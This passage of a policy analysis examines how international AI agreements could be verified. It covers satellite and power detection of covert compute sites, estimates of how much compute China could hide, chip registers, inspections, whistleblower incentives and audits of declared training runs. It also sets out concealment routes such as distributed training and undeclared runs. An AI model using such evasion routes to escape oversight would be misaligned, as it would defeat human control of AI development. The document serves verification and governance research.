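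The table compares these sites with two limits from proposed international agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The times in the table assume that the chips reach 35% of their rated 8-bit speed, as in the earlier examples.

| Site (H100e) | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
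|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 4 hours | 167 days |
| 10,000 | Heavy cooling on a small building | 40 hours | 4.6 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 17 days | 46 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 167 days | over 450 years |

If only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP are dangerous, a violator needs a site that satellites will probably detect. If 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, hardware that fits in a shipping container can finish the run in half a year. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could repeat its final training run in about 55 days. As algorithms improve, more of the programmes that matter become small enough to miss.

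These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who wanted to hide it could put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress that few people have studied deliberate concealment. Electricity records would help because a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws roughly the same power day and night. But outsiders can't see those records without the utility's cooperation, and a government running a covert programme is unlikely to allow that.

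People are harder to hide than chips in one respect, because they can talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many changed jobs or disappeared from view. Suppose each person in a programme independently has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. A programme of 500 people would have an 8% chance of going the year without a leak, compared with 78% for a programme of 50. Real leaks aren't independent, and a frightened workforce may leak far less. AI systems may also soon do most of the research, in which case a covert programme would need fewer people.

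A covert programme could also spread its chips across many small sites and link them over the internet. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret". That conclusion applies to a world where governments track chips under MIRI's proposed agreement. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and it has a reason to be optimistic about detection because an agreement with an obvious loophole would be harder to win support for.

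Research is the hardest activity to detect. About half of the new methods behind V3 and Meta's Llama 3 model came from experiments on less than 8 H100e, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually has to test its ideas on more chips. A small hidden group might invent something important but be unable to confirm it without those larger tests.

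### An estimate for China

The best-known attempt to quantify this likelihood comes from the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other inspect their data centres. For the scenario, the group had to estimate how much China could cheat.

Its supplement on covert projects estimates that China could secretly gather between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI compute by the time the deal starts. A reader quotes the estimate in the comments on the group's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the scenario's policies are competent. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world in 2029, so the range would be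 roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million, and someone replied that this does not account for the chance of detection.

The estimate concerns what China could do "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", which is a weaker condition than going unnoticed. In the invented example above, the analyst reached 38% and still had no unambiguous evidence. China might therefore gather 1% of the world's compute under heavy suspicion, and the American government would have to decide whether that suspicion was enough to abandon the deal.

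Today, 0.1% to 1.4% would be about 22,000 to 310,000 H100e. This range overlaps with the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out, although a project at the top would probably need several sites. The lower end is close to the fleet that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had when it built V3 and R1.

Smugglers may already have exceeded the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world total, more than twice the top of that range. But the smugglers had several years, faced weaker enforcement than the scenario assumes, and left enough evidence for indictments. They also supplied many buyers, so a covert programme would have received only part of the smuggled compute.

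Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would find the rest. Alexander helped write the scenario but is not listed as an author. Most AI chips are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. Alexander reports the group's estimate that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Public researchers have linked only 78% of frontier AI chips to an owner. Governments could demand records that researchers can't see, so 98.5% may be achievable, but nobody has yet located that share.

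### How far would a hidden project get?

A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, who appears to be one of the scenario's authors, estimates that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The project would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because monitors would check what people ask those models to do. The commenter puts the chance of a covert project reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance of the deal collapsing or badly weakening by then at around 50%. The authors therefore worry more about open failure than about secret cheating.

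The 10% depends heavily on how much a lack of chips slows research. The group's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute progresses six times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the pattern continues, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 14 years to do what takes the leaders one year. The 80% interval corresponds to a range of 6 to 22 years.

Tadepalli's formula treats labour and research compute as separate inputs to progress, and it gives a shorter delay if labour stays the same. Cutting compute by a factor of 30 would then slow progress by a factor of only 4.6. The difference makes sense if AI systems do the research, because a project with fewer chips also has fewer researchers. A covert programme with a large human staff might therefore move faster than the AI Futures Project expects, but it would be more likely to leak.

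In a follow-up post, the group writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". They don't know whether governments could tell early on if models were safe from theft. This matters because a covert project that stole a frontier model could skip years of work. They also want better ways to limit how much a project could learn by training on the outputs of legal models.

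Some readers think the estimate is too reassuring. In the discussion of the scenario, one argues that researchers will probably find a far more efficient way for AI to learn, which would make small hidden projects dangerous. Another points out that if the American and Chinese governments both had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing. A third replies that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, so a breakthrough on a small cluster is unlikely. One of the scenario's authors adds that people have long tried and failed to copy the brain's design. Neither reply rules out a breakthrough, and the forecast runs to 2040, which leaves plenty of time for one.

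Others think a covert project is less of a threat than the estimate suggests. A project cut off from the chip supply can't easily replace chips that break, and a government frightened enough of AI to sign the deal may not want to cheat on it.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the assumptions instead. Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the inspectors and their equipment, even though the scenario describes its inspection system as working without trust. Friedman also notes that the scenario's authors individually give their plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. The 0.1% to 1.4% range applies only if that plan is carried out, so it is little help in estimating how much compute China or anyone else could hide today, when no government has the right to inspect a rival's data centres.

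### What would inspectors add?

Several research groups have worked out what such a right could involve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists up to a hundred measures. Harack, Caputo and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Baker and colleagues focus on large uses of compute (thousands of chips for several months) so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the three works and found that all include chip registers, on-site inspectors, inspections at short notice and protection for whistleblowers.

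A chip register would record each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. It is feasible because so few companies make the parts. TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. With a register, investigators could ask an owner to produce a particular chip instead of searching the world for data centres. The register would work best for new chips, because for the millions already sold it would depend on honest declarations and old sales records. Inspectors would also have to test the chips to rule out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

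Routine visits to declared sites would not find a secret one, as Iraq showed. Inspectors need the right to go wherever they suspect one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host can't refuse. No member has ever done so. Governments may worry about the embarrassment of finding nothing, which would be common. At the false-alarm rate in the example above, inspectors would visit about six suspicious countries for every real programme.

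Whistleblowers could reveal a project that satellites and registers had missed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to someone who risks prison for exposing a state programme.

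Together these measures could catch more cheats. If they raised the chance of noticing a programme from 50% to 90%, each year without an alarm would also be much stronger evidence that no programme existed.

Most of this verification technology doesn't exist yet. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system for checking how existing data centres use their chips, but it is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and policy experts to point out errors. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years. Until then, governments have to rely on what they can see by themselves, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop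 their own means of monitoring AI compute.

### Finding an undisclosed model in a known data centre

Measures for finding hidden data centres are little use for detecting a secret model in a known one. A chip register would confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are, and a satellite would confirm that they are running, but neither could show whether they are being used for a new frontier model or for an old one that answers customers' questions.

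Inspectors could learn more by checking how the owner uses the chips. The owner would declare its large training runs and save copies of the model at different points in each run. Inspectors would take a random sample of the stretches between copies, repeat the calculations and compare each result with the next saved copy. If a tenth of the stretches were false, checking 30 at random would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

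The owner could still leave a whole run out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to account for all of a site's large-scale computing, so that the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done. Suppose inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100e can account for 95% of the computing. The missing 5% equals 5,000 H100e, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nine times the compute used to train V3. Further training of an existing model is even easier to miss. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to turn V3 into R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 147,000 chip-hours, or about 30 hours on 5,000 chips.

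A complete record of training would show that an undisclosed model exists and how much compute went into it, but not what it can do. Learning that requires testing the model or talking to people who have used it. Scher and Thiergart consider secret internal models harder to monitor than public ones, and suggest learning about them through spies, leaks, whistleblowers, interviews and hacking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes regularly testing a developer's models for improvements that its declared work can't explain.

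| Measure | Could it find a covert programme? | Could it reveal an undisclosed model at a known site? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Yes, if the missing chips were on it | No |
| Routine site visits | No | Only with access to records or models |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes, if someone already suspects the site | Only with access to records or models |
| Checks on declared use | No | Yes, but not what the model can do |
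| Tests of the developer's models | No | Yes, if the developer hands over the right model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes |

Current disclosure laws rely mostly on developers' own reports, which the United Nations brief says are no substitute for outside checks. METR's review of Anthropic, which covered three unreleased models, is a current example of an outside check, but it depended on Anthropic's consent. Treaty inspectors would need the right to see a company's models and records even if the company or its government objected.
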